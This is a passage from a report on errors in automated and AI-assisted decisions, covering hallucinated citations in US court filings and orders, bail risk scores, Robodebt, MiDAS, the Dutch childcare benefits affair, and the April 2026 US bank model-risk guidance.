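Replacing a supplier is also slow when the lender has built its software around that supplier's services. The IBM Institute for Business Value found that 88% of organisations were moving or planning to move work to a different cloud provider, but that only 25% of that work was easy to move. The AI Consortium's members suggested in June that firms prepare for failures in four steps: identify the type of failure, choose signals that would reveal it, decide what evidence is needed to diagnose it, and set up controls to contain it. If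 the lender received a bad update, a jump in refusals could reveal the problem, a log of model versions could help diagnose it, and the lender could contain it by returning to the previous version, if the supplier still offers it.

### Whether weak governance does harm

A missing inventory does no harm by itself, and serious damage appears to be far rarer than such gaps. In IBM's survey, 77% of organisations said that AI adoption was outpacing their governance. If weak governance reliably led to serious damage, most large organisations would be in visible trouble. The average of 54 incidents is consistent with many organisations having had none, since a few heavy users of agents could account for most of the total.

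IBM counted only the incidents that organisations detected, so its count leaves out damage that weak governance hides. This is only part of the answer, and a record with no incidents is not in itself evidence of hidden harm.

The IBM Institute for Business Value reports that organisations that build controls into their systems had 25% fewer incidents than those that rely on manual governance, while running 16 times as many agents. If both figures describe the same groups, the better-controlled organisations had about 95% fewer incidents per agent. A gap that large probably has other causes too, such as these organisations using agents for simpler work or counting more systems as agents. The institute warns that its results are associations and do not prove causation. Official inquiries into government benefit and debt systems have traced serious harm to institutional failure, but governments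 hold inquiries after disasters, so these cases do not show how often weak governance leads to disaster.

A lender can at least estimate its own exposure. In the earlier example, lost oversight did as much harm as ordinary errors when there was a one-in-three chance each year of a harmful change that ran for nine months. Guo notes that Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026, so a customer that always used the newest one would have switched four times. If the lender makes four switches a year without testing them, and each has about a one-in-ten chance of being that harmful, the yearly chance is again about one in three.

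## Courts and lawyers

Mistakes in court filings are usually public, unlike a lender's, and opposing lawyers have good reason to look for them. Courts have therefore left an unusually detailed record of wrong AI outputs, but it covers filings far better than it covers the scores and private research that judges rely on.

### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material, and readers can suggest cases. *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated content. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

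By 10 October 2026 the database held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the entries and counted 885 US cases involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The other 20 or so involved experts, judges and others.

In about three-fifths of the US cases, the user had no organisation whose oversight could have failed. A tenant who asks a chatbot for precedents, for example, has no compliance department. A more accurate chatbot would have helped, and so would checking each citation. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that anyone can do this with free tools.

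Invented cases made up 53% of the 3,609 recorded errors that the legal website LawDistrict analysed, according to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). Another 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Invented cases are probably a smaller share of all the errors in filings, because misdescriptions of real cases are harder to spot.

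Penalties are mostly modest. Vaquill AI found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases involving US lawyers. A dollar amount above $1 appears in 158 of the 587. The median is $3,000, and some amounts include the opponent's costs. The largest is $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where fake cases were removed from a filing but the statements of law they had supported stayed in, which the court called a coverup.

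### Why the count is not an error rate

The database misses many errors. On 31 March 2026, US courts issued 17 decisions that noted suspected hallucinations, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026). The legal blog gives three reasons to think there are many more. Many hallucinations go unnoticed, judges don't mention many of the ones that are noticed, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely reach the services that Charlotin and others can search.

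The database may also attribute some human mistakes to AI. In 466 of the 587 cases involving US lawyers, the entry lists the tool as "implied" or "unidentified", and lawyers were misquoting cases long before chatbots existed.

An error rate would need two numbers:

error rate = AI-assisted filings with a false citation ÷ all AI-assisted filings

The database lists 361 cases involving US lawyers for 2026 up to October. It includes only faulty filings that courts recorded, and it doesn't show how many filings lawyers made with AI. If courts recorded one in ten faulty filings and lawyers made a million AI-assisted filings, 3,610 were faulty and the error rate was 0.36%. If courts recorded half of the faulty filings and lawyers made ten million with AI, the rate was 0.007%. The 361 cases are consistent with both rates, although the first is 50 times the second.

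Wider use of AI may partly explain the rise from 14 such cases in 2024 to 207 in 2025, as it may for the Canadian increase. In a survey Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates, mostly law students working at firms, said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

### Are the cases still increasing?

Two reports seem to conflict on whether cases are increasing. Legal Reader counts 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. But Keckley (2026) reports in Law360, a legal news service, that a legal scholar found cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026.

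Both reports can be true, because the first compares the first half of 2026 with all of 2025, and the second compares each quarter with the one before. Suppose there were 30, 80, 166 and 250 US cases in the four quarters of 2025, then 310 and 264 in the first two quarters of 2026. The half-year total of 574 would exceed the 526 for all of 2025, even though the quarterly number had started to fall. The reports also cover different places, and nearly a third of the cases in Charlotin's database come from outside the United States.

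The drop may be smaller than it looks, because later additions could still raise the summer figures. Charlotin's total grew by 729 between 17 May and 10 October, or about five a day, and some of those additions were probably older decisions found late.

If the fall is real, lawyers may be checking more, or their tools may be hallucinating less, as recent tests suggest. Judges may also have tired of writing about the problem. The scholar Keckley cites had recently warned that the risks of AI in litigation now go beyond hallucinations. This warning fits the tests in which a legal research tool rarely hallucinated but often missed a requirement, and the database would not include arguments that the AI failed to suggest.

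### The duty to verify

US courts hold the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for it, whatever tool produced the text. Vaquill AI traces this duty to Rule 11 of the federal rules of civil procedure and to Formal Opinion 512 of the American Bar Association (ABA). In *Farris*, a 2026 case about a filing prepared with a Westlaw product, a federal appeals court warned that the risk remains even when a trusted legal supplier sells the tool. The ABA opinion also requires managers at law firms to set clear policies on AI use. Under the opinion, how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task.

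A lawyer's conduct after an error is found can matter as much as the error itself. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. It also suggested that prompt disclosure might have reduced the penalty.

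False quotations can also reach the court after a reviewer has caught fabrications in the draft. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft written by the chatbot Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course, but granted part of the motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits.

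### Mata v. Avianca

A 2023 case made the problem famous. According to Charlotin's entry, lawyers at Levidow, Levidow & Oberman were opposing a motion to dismiss their client's injury claim against the airline Avianca. Their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT. Their submission cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the firm's lawyers stood by them and submitted purported copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

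Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found bad faith, and punished them for continuing to defend the fake opinions as well as for failing to check them.

Wrong output was the decisive hazard. The chatbot invented the cases, and the lawyers would have discovered this before filing if they had looked up any one of them in a legal database. The firm contributed by giving them a research service that didn't cover the work, but preventing this didn't require complicated governance.

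### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious US law firms, filed an emergency motion on 9 April 2026 in a New York bankruptcy court in a case about Prince Global Holdings. According to Legal Cheek (2026), the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed legal authorities and cited a case that did not exist. Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, apologised to the judge on 18 April.

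Dietderich's letter refers to the firm's "comprehensive policies and training requirements", according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the firm did not follow its protocols. Its standard review of the document then missed the errors too, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*. The firm learned of the errors from its opponent.

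Lost oversight seems more decisive here than the tool's inaccuracy. A more accurate tool would also have prevented the error, but by April 2026 every large firm knew that AI could invent citations. This firm had written rules for that reason, but no reliable way to tell whether anyone had followed them before the motion went out. It could have required a named person to open each cited authority and record having done so before anyone could file. At three minutes each, 50 citations would take two and a half hours, which is a long time in an emergency but a much smaller burden than a public apology.

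Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) notes that the firm had asked for relief *ex parte*, meaning without the other side being heard first. A court that grants such a request may act before the opponent has read the citations, so the opponent in this case might have caught the errors too late.

The firm later re-reviewed its other filings in the matter and found no more errors that it attributed to AI. One bad motion doesn't show that the firm's policies usually fail, and the firm has not published how often its lawyers skip the checks.

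### A judge's order in Mississippi

In July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked parts of a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges, which teachers, students and others had challenged. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that his order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, quoted phrases that do not appear in the law and cited declarations from four people who may not exist.

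The state pointed out errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version, refused to restore the original to the public record and called the mistakes "clerical". The corrected version still cited a decision that does not exist. The news site Mississippi Today questioned that citation the same month, but it was still in the order when the case reached the Fifth Circuit.

In an October 2025 letter to be forwarded to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order. An early draft was then posted without going through the chambers' usual checks. Wingate called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight".

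Posting the wrong draft could explain the errors in the first order, but it cannot by itself explain an invented case in the corrected version. Most likely, the chambers removed the errors the state had listed and did not check the rest.

On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction that Wingate had issued after the temporary order, and sent the case to a different judge. It did not decide whether the law was constitutional, and it imposed no sanction. The ruling rested on serious errors of law in the injunction as well as on the hallucinations, which mattered most in the decision to change judges. Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) quotes the court's objection that Wingate had removed the false facts without explaining why the order should stand without them.

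Perplexity's output, or the clerk's use of it, caused the problem, but loss of oversight did more to prolong it. The draft bypassed the chambers' review process, and when the chambers later received a specific warning, they corrected only part of the order. A full check that day would have limited the damage to two days. Instead, the plaintiffs, who had fabricated nothing, lost their injunction after 15 months and had to continue before a new judge.

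Wingate's new procedure requires a second clerk to review every draft independently and staff to attach a printout of every cited case. The printouts should prevent citations to cases that don't exist. Plaintiffs' and witnesses' names come from the case file, not from cited cases, so catching an invented one depends on the second clerk.

### When the judge does the research

Wingate's errors were discovered because they were in the order itself. If a judge asks a chatbot how courts usually read a statute, and the answer shapes the ruling without appearing in it, the parties cannot check that answer and may not even know that the judge used AI.

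Appeals courts can also have difficulty telling whether a trial judge used AI in a particular case. In *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott* (February 2026), the Fifth Circuit noted that the trial judge had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI in a Texas election case, but that "whether it was this case is uncertain", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). JetStream Security's *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI* (2026) argues that the newspaper article did not support any suggestion of misconduct. A record of what the judge asked the AI, and in which case, would have shown whether it was used in this one.

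The known cases involve visible mistakes. A second federal judge told the Senate committee that staff had used AI on a flawed order that skipped normal review. An Oklahoma judge admitted using ChatGPT for research on an order with two fictitious citations, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). Cases in which a judge received a misleading summary of a real citation would be much harder to find.

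### Risk scores in bail and sentencing

Many US courts also use scores that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or face arrest again. Most of these scores come from simple statistical formulas rather than language models. Judges consult them when setting bail and, in some states, when sentencing.

The best-known dispute is over COMPAS, a commercial score of defendants' risk of reoffending. *Machine Bias* (2016), by Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica, examined its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants and about 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that similar shares of Black and white defendants with high scores went on to reoffend, so a high score meant much the same for both groups.

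Both were right about the numbers. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 300 of the 1,000 in another. A score flags 70% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of its flags are correct in each. In the first group, it flags 350 people who reoffend and about 233 who don't, which is 47% of the 500 who don't reoffend. In the second, it flags 210 people who reoffend and 140 who don't, which is 20% of the 700 who don't reoffend. Several researchers proved around the same time that an imperfect score cannot equalise all these measures when the groups reoffend at different rates. A better model reduces the conflict, but somebody still has to make the governance decision about which kind of error to equalise.

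In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS risk scores at sentencing, although the defendant could not inspect the formula, which was a trade secret. The court required written warnings about the scores' limits and barred judges from making a score the deciding factor, so the safeguard was the judge's freedom to disagree with it.

Later studies suggest that judges' freedom to override a score's recommendation is a much stronger safeguard in some courts than in others. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail judges who had this freedom. About 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information the score lacked.

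*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which showing judges a risk score did not make their decisions on cash bail more accurate. The score alone would have done worse than the judges. These results point in the opposite direction from the first study's but do not flatly contradict them, because the places and scores differ and the first study looks only at what happens when judges depart from the recommendation. A court cannot assume from either study that its own judges make better decisions than the score it uses.

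Judges may also override a score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac found that risk scores changed Virginia judges' sentences, but that judges were often lenient with young defendants, whom the scores rated as high risk. The scores did not detectably reduce imprisonment or reoffending. A judge who is lenient because he or she thinks youth reduces blame has not made a mistake about the forecast, so a court that counted every override as a corrected error would misjudge both the score and the judge.

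### Which errors come to light

Wrong outputs are the most common hazard in the public record, and most of them come from people working without a law firm. But the record includes only errors that an opponent or a judge could see. An opposing lawyer gains by exposing a fake case and can do it in minutes. A defendant who receives a high risk score can challenge a false criminal record, but usually cannot show that the prediction was wrong. Detention also hides what the defendant would have done if released, just as refusing a loan hides whether the applicant would have repaid it.

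A fault in a bail risk score could do more harm than many fake citations before anyone noticed. Suppose an update to a county's bail software causes it to count dismissed charges as convictions. The county scores 5,000 defendants a year, and the fault moves 200 of them into the high-risk group. If judges detain 100 of those people for 20 days each when they would otherwise have released them, the fault adds 2,000 days of detention in a year.

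As with the lender's faulty update, no single case would look unusual to a judge. A defence lawyer who compared one client's score with the court file might find the dismissed charge and get that score corrected. To find the other 199, someone would have to notice that the share of defendants rated high risk had risen by four percentage points. That person would also need the authority to suspend the score while the county investigated.

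## Government benefit and debt decisions

Faulty government systems have wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money or committing fraud. Court filings and press reports can show that such errors happened, but official inquiries can also explain why they continued, because investigators could read the agencies' emails, drafts and legal advice.

Robodebt, an Australian debt-collection scheme, and MiDAS, a fraud-detection system in Michigan, applied fixed rules that people had written, so they were not AI. The Dutch tax authority used machine learning to choose which childcare claims to check, and a fixed rule about repayment. A 2025 report by the consulting firm Deloitte for the Australian government contained errors from a language model.

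### How Robodebt invented debts

Australians on income-tested benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depends on that fortnight's income. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government checked these reports against tax records, which gave only longer-term totals. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes how the system spread the total evenly over the fortnights and compared this average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to prove that the report was right or face a debt.

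Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. A casual worker, however, might earn A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she claims a benefit. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She correctly reports no income and receives A$6,500 in total.

| | Actual | Averaged |
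|---|---|---|
| Income in each benefit fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption of steady pay is false, as it was for many real workers. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports that about 53% of Australian casual workers had pay that varied between pay periods. It also quotes a student who had worked full-time for six months before claiming a benefit. The government had averaged the student's earnings over the whole year.

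According to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people may have been overpaid, so the A$1.763 billion measures debts without a proper legal basis, not the total error.

### Warnings about Robodebt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, reconstructed what officials knew. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the legislation. The table draws on a summary of the inquiry's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

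| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Human Services found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from manual calculations | It continued to develop the proposal |
| 2014 to January 2015 | Social Services staff advised that averaging conflicted with the law | Human Services removed references to averaging from a ministerial brief |
| Mid-2015 | About 60% of people in a pilot did not respond to the department | A brief on the results did not go to the department's head |
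| Early 2016 | A compliance officer warned that staff lacked the information to calculate debts properly | The online system went live in July |
| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging was not enough evidence of a debt | The government did not appeal, but kept averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm sent draft advice on whether averaging was lawful | Social Services paid for the advice but never had it finalised |
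| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that a woman challenging her debt had good prospects | Officials took five months to brief the Solicitor-General |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful | The minister announced the end of debts based solely on averaging eight weeks later |

The 95% figure covers debts that differed from a manual calculation, whether too high or too low, so these debts were not necessarily imaginary. But the department could see from the figure before launch that the method rarely produced the right amount.

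Ministers on the Cabinet's spending committee approved the scheme in March 2015, based on a proposal that did not mention averaging and said the government would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry in early 2017. Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman, then provided it with a false explanation of why the advice no longer applied. Both departments later cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme.

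The government also defended the scheme with a misleading statistic. It said that about 80% of the initial letters sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. Neither figure measured accuracy, because the casual worker's invented A$5,850 debt would have counted among the 80% if she had failed to find her old payslips.

In 2017 the government required a person to complete a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging, but this did not fix the method. Over the next three financial years, roughly 52% to 66% of debts still relied on averaging. A tribunal could cancel one person's debt, but the Royal Commission concluded that individual appeals had no effect on a failure of this scale.

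### Costs and compensation

The government had budgeted for A$4.77 billion in savings. The Royal Commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run, suspend and unwind, a net loss of A$565 million. That estimate predates the latest settlement, and The New Daily (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion after several class actions.

The government refunded money it had collected and cancelled outstanding debts. It also paid about A$112 million in 2022 under the first class-action settlement. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. That averages about A$3,800 for each of the roughly 125,000 registered claimants. Claimants who choose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, but payments based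 on individual assessments will not start until about mid-2028.

Refunds could not undo all the harm. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts under the scheme, and it was confident there were other such deaths.

Accurate outputs would have prevented the invented debts but not all the distress, because the scheme also failed to recognise people too ill or vulnerable to respond, including some who did owe money. Correcting the scheme in 2014, before its launch, could have prevented almost all the harm. The Royal Commission considered that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme in early 2017, when about two-thirds of its life up to November 2019 still lay ahead. If the debts had built up evenly, stopping then would have avoided well over A$1 billion of them, though the actual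 pace varied.

### What an inquiry can see

Three official bodies examined Robodebt, and their conclusions about what officials knew depended on the evidence each had and the question it was answering. When the Federal Court approved the first settlement in 2021, the judge found little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and he thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. It found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

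The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which applied a narrower test. Its *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Investigators can disagree about an individual's responsibility even when they have the internal documents.

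An incident database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, usually depends on what outsiders can see. An entry written in early 2017 could have recorded that averaging produced false debts, but not that the department's own test had predicted this in 2014. What the department knew affects the remedy, because a department unaware of a fault needs better monitoring, while one that knows and continues needs somebody outside it who can obtain the documents and stop the system.

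### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' information with employers' records and sent questionnaires about discrepancies. If a claimant did not reply in time, the software could record fraud without any employee examining the case. It sometimes spread a worker's pay evenly over a quarter, the same averaging error as in Robodebt. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit.

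Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that MiDAS had wrongly accused at least 20,000 people by August 2015. It also gives an error rate of 92%, apparently because only 8% of fraud findings survived appeal. Appealed cases are a poor sample, since innocent people have more reason to appeal, but the agency's own review of 22,427 fully automated findings gave a similar result, with no fraud in about 93% of them.

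The agency should have recognised the problem from the appeals it was losing. But many people never appealed, because the agency had not properly notified them of the accusation. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) notes that the station had spent a year reporting on innocent people whom the agency had fined tens of thousands of dollars. In autumn 2015, under pressure from such reports and a lawsuit, the agency said employees would start double-checking the software's findings.

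Accurate outputs would have prevented nearly all of this harm, because the main injury was a false accusation. Faster correction would also have prevented much of it. If the accusations were spread evenly over the 22 months, the agency would have spared about 14,500 of the 20,000 people by stopping the automatic findings after six months.

Repairing the harm took much longer. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported refunds of only US$722,093, which it owed in 13% of the reversed cases. A US$20 million settlement followed, according to a January 2024 news report cited by the University of Michigan (2024). The agency kept the MiDAS software, and Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that rules in it were still helping to close fraud investigations between 2020 and 2022.

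### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit claims for risk, and officials examined claims with high scores. The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, which the country's data protection authority later found discriminatory. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because their childminding agency was under suspicion, so the model was only one of the ways parents were caught up in the benefits scandal.

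A strict repayment rule then turned small problems into ruinous debts. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove she had paid the last €200 of her own share might have to repay the full €10,000. Tens of thousands of families were affected. There seems to be no published error rate showing how many of them the model selected wrongly.

Officials were warned in this case too. In 2017 one of the tax authority's lawyers advised that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, and the national ombudsman published a critical report. But the highest administrative court upheld the repayment rule until October 2019. A parliamentary committee condemned the treatment of parents in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

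A more accurate and less discriminatory model would have spared many families an investigation. It would not have helped the parent with €200 missing, and a model better at finding small discrepancies might have subjected more parents like her to the same repayment rule. Acting on the 2017 warnings would have limited the damage for families still facing demands, but many had lost their benefits years earlier. They could have had relief sooner only if the courts or parliament had changed the rule.

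### Did failed oversight determine the size of the harm?

In these cases, a bad method seems to have started the harm, and failed oversight seems to have determined how large it became. The rules in MiDAS, for example, produced false accusations from the beginning, and the number grew for as long as the agency ignored the results of appeals.

In Robodebt, oversight failed before the method caused any harm. The Department of Human Services had the test results and legal objections before the Cabinet committee approved the scheme. The formula used earlier for the lender, which multiplies harm by the time to discovery, therefore fits Robodebt less well. The harm depended on the five years between discovering the fault and stopping it. Better monitoring would have added little to what the department already knew.

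In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the harm came from a harsh rule, suspicious officials and a model. Better oversight of the model alone would have left the rule in place.

Selection bias also weakens this reading. Governments rarely hold major inquiries into bad methods that they corrected quickly, so the best-documented cases are mostly ones in which correction failed. These cases show how much harm failed correction can do, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because they would show the same pattern even if most faulty systems were fixed promptly.

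### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a report it had commissioned from Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report reviewed the system that automates penalties for job seekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. The report also included an invented quotation from a court ruling on Robodebt.

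That October, a corrected version of the report disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model, GPT-4o, for part of the work. Deloitte refunded the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

The immediate hazard was wrong output, which Deloitte or the department would have caught by checking the references. No job seeker is known to have lost money because of the false references. An outsider found them within about two months, mainly because the report was public and readers could check whether each reference existed. If the model had instead misdescribed how the penalty system worked, and the department had changed the system in response, the error could have affected many job seekers with no fake citation to reveal it.

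### How far the older cases carry over to AI

The most damaging decisions in the Robodebt scheme were to make people disprove the system's output and to keep using the system after warnings. Robodebt did not use AI, but a government could make the same decisions about an AI model. AI researcher Anton van den Hengel objected to using Robodebt as a warning about AI. In the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less* (2023), he said that the scheme involved no AI, only human decisions applied at scale.

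A better model might have produced fewer false debts. But it still could not have calculated the casual worker's pay for a particular fortnight from her annual total, and a good estimate is not evidence that she owes money. The government needed better data, and in July 2019 it began moving to a system in which employers report pay to the tax office each payday.

Greater accuracy could also make the remaining errors harder to expose. If a model had wrongly assigned debts to only 5% of the 433,000 people, about 21,650 would still have received false demands. They would have been among many people who did owe money, so each would have found it harder to convince a journalist or tribunal that the system was at fault.

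Fixed rules are easier to challenge than machine-learning models. Anyone who knew Robodebt's rule could repeat the calculation by hand, and a court could declare the method invalid for everyone in the same position. If a machine-learning model had produced the debts, a lawyer who proved one score wrong might learn little about whether the next was wrong too. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish their rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and that a public body audit automated decisions. Publishing the formula would have been enough to expose Robodebt's income averaging, but auditors of a machine-learning model would also need its data and test results.

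Current AI may also leave inquiries with less evidence. Robodebt needed a budget proposal, legal advice and a Cabinet committee's approval, all of which produced documents. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, point out that an employee can adopt an AI tool in minutes, while governments take months or years to write rules for it. Their argument concerns cybersecurity and draws on existing literature rather than new cases, but it also applies to benefit decisions. If a benefits officer consults an unlisted chatbot, like the loan officer in the earlier example, a later inquiry may find no record of its advice.

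## Banks and lenders

Large banks are supposed to keep a record of every model that matters to their business. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance on how to keep these records and test the models, and banks invested heavily in following it. In April 2026, the regulators replaced it with looser guidance that excludes generative AI and AI agents, just as many banks were adopting both.

### Model risk management step by step

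Model risk management is the set of rules banks use to list, test, approve and monitor the models they rely on. Suppose a bank builds a model that predicts which small businesses will default on a loan. The bank first enters the model in an inventory, along with its purpose, owner, data sources and known weaknesses. The inventory may show that the model shares data with another that estimates how much to set aside for bad loans, in which case one faulty data feed could make the bank both lend too much and set aside too little.

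The bank next decides how closely to examine the model. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), this depends on how much the bank's decisions rely on the output and how important the model's purpose is. A model used to price $5 billion of loans needs more testing than one used to predict how many customers will visit a branch.

Testers, ideally people who did not build the model, then check whether its design makes sense and compare its predictions with what borrowers did. If the model predicts that 4% of 10,000 borrowers will default, the bank expects 400 defaults, and chance alone would rarely move the number outside 360 to 440. If 600 default, the model underestimates the risk. If 12 out of only 200 borrowers default, the rate is also 6%, but chance could easily explain the difference from the expected eight. These estimates assume that borrowers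 default independently. A recession can push many into default together, so the testers should also try the model on data from bad years.

A manager or committee then approves the model for a stated use. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may urgently need a model before testing is complete, and suggests limiting the model's use or watching it more closely in the meantime. After approval, the bank keeps comparing the model's predictions with actual results, and adjusts or rebuilds the model if its performance gets worse.

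Someone has to be able to object throughout this process. The Federal Reserve calls this "effective challenge" and expects the people who do it to have expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get the model changed. In Robodebt, several officials and lawyers had the expertise to see the fault but lacked the standing to stop the scheme.

The procedure covers both hazards. Testing mainly concerns output accuracy, while the inventory, approval and challenge belong to organisational oversight. The Federal Reserve also warns that a sound model with accurate outputs can still be very risky if people misuse it. For example, the small-business model might predict well for restaurants with three years of accounts, but a manager under pressure to lend might start using it for restaurants that have not opened yet.

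### What the April 2026 guidance changed

The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance on 17 April 2026 as SR 26-2, jointly with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

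The regulators now expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The previous threshold was $1 billion, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The regulators also promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. Orrick notes that the new text puts less weight on keeping testers organisationally separate from developers and drops the detailed discussion of override analysis, the study of cases where staff rejected a model's output. That analysis could show a lender whether its reviewers were catching errors or adding them.

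The case for loosening the rules is reasonable. Banks and the OCC had both suggested that the old guidance was being applied more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. A small bank that retests a minor model every year has less staff time for the model that approves its mortgages. But the old guidance probably also helped risk staff win arguments with impatient managers, because they could say that an examiner would object.

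The most important change for AI is in the scope. The regulators exclude generative and agentic AI because they consider these systems "novel and rapidly evolving". They also exclude simple arithmetic and fixed rules that don't rest on statistical, economic or financial theory. The result for a lender would look roughly like this:

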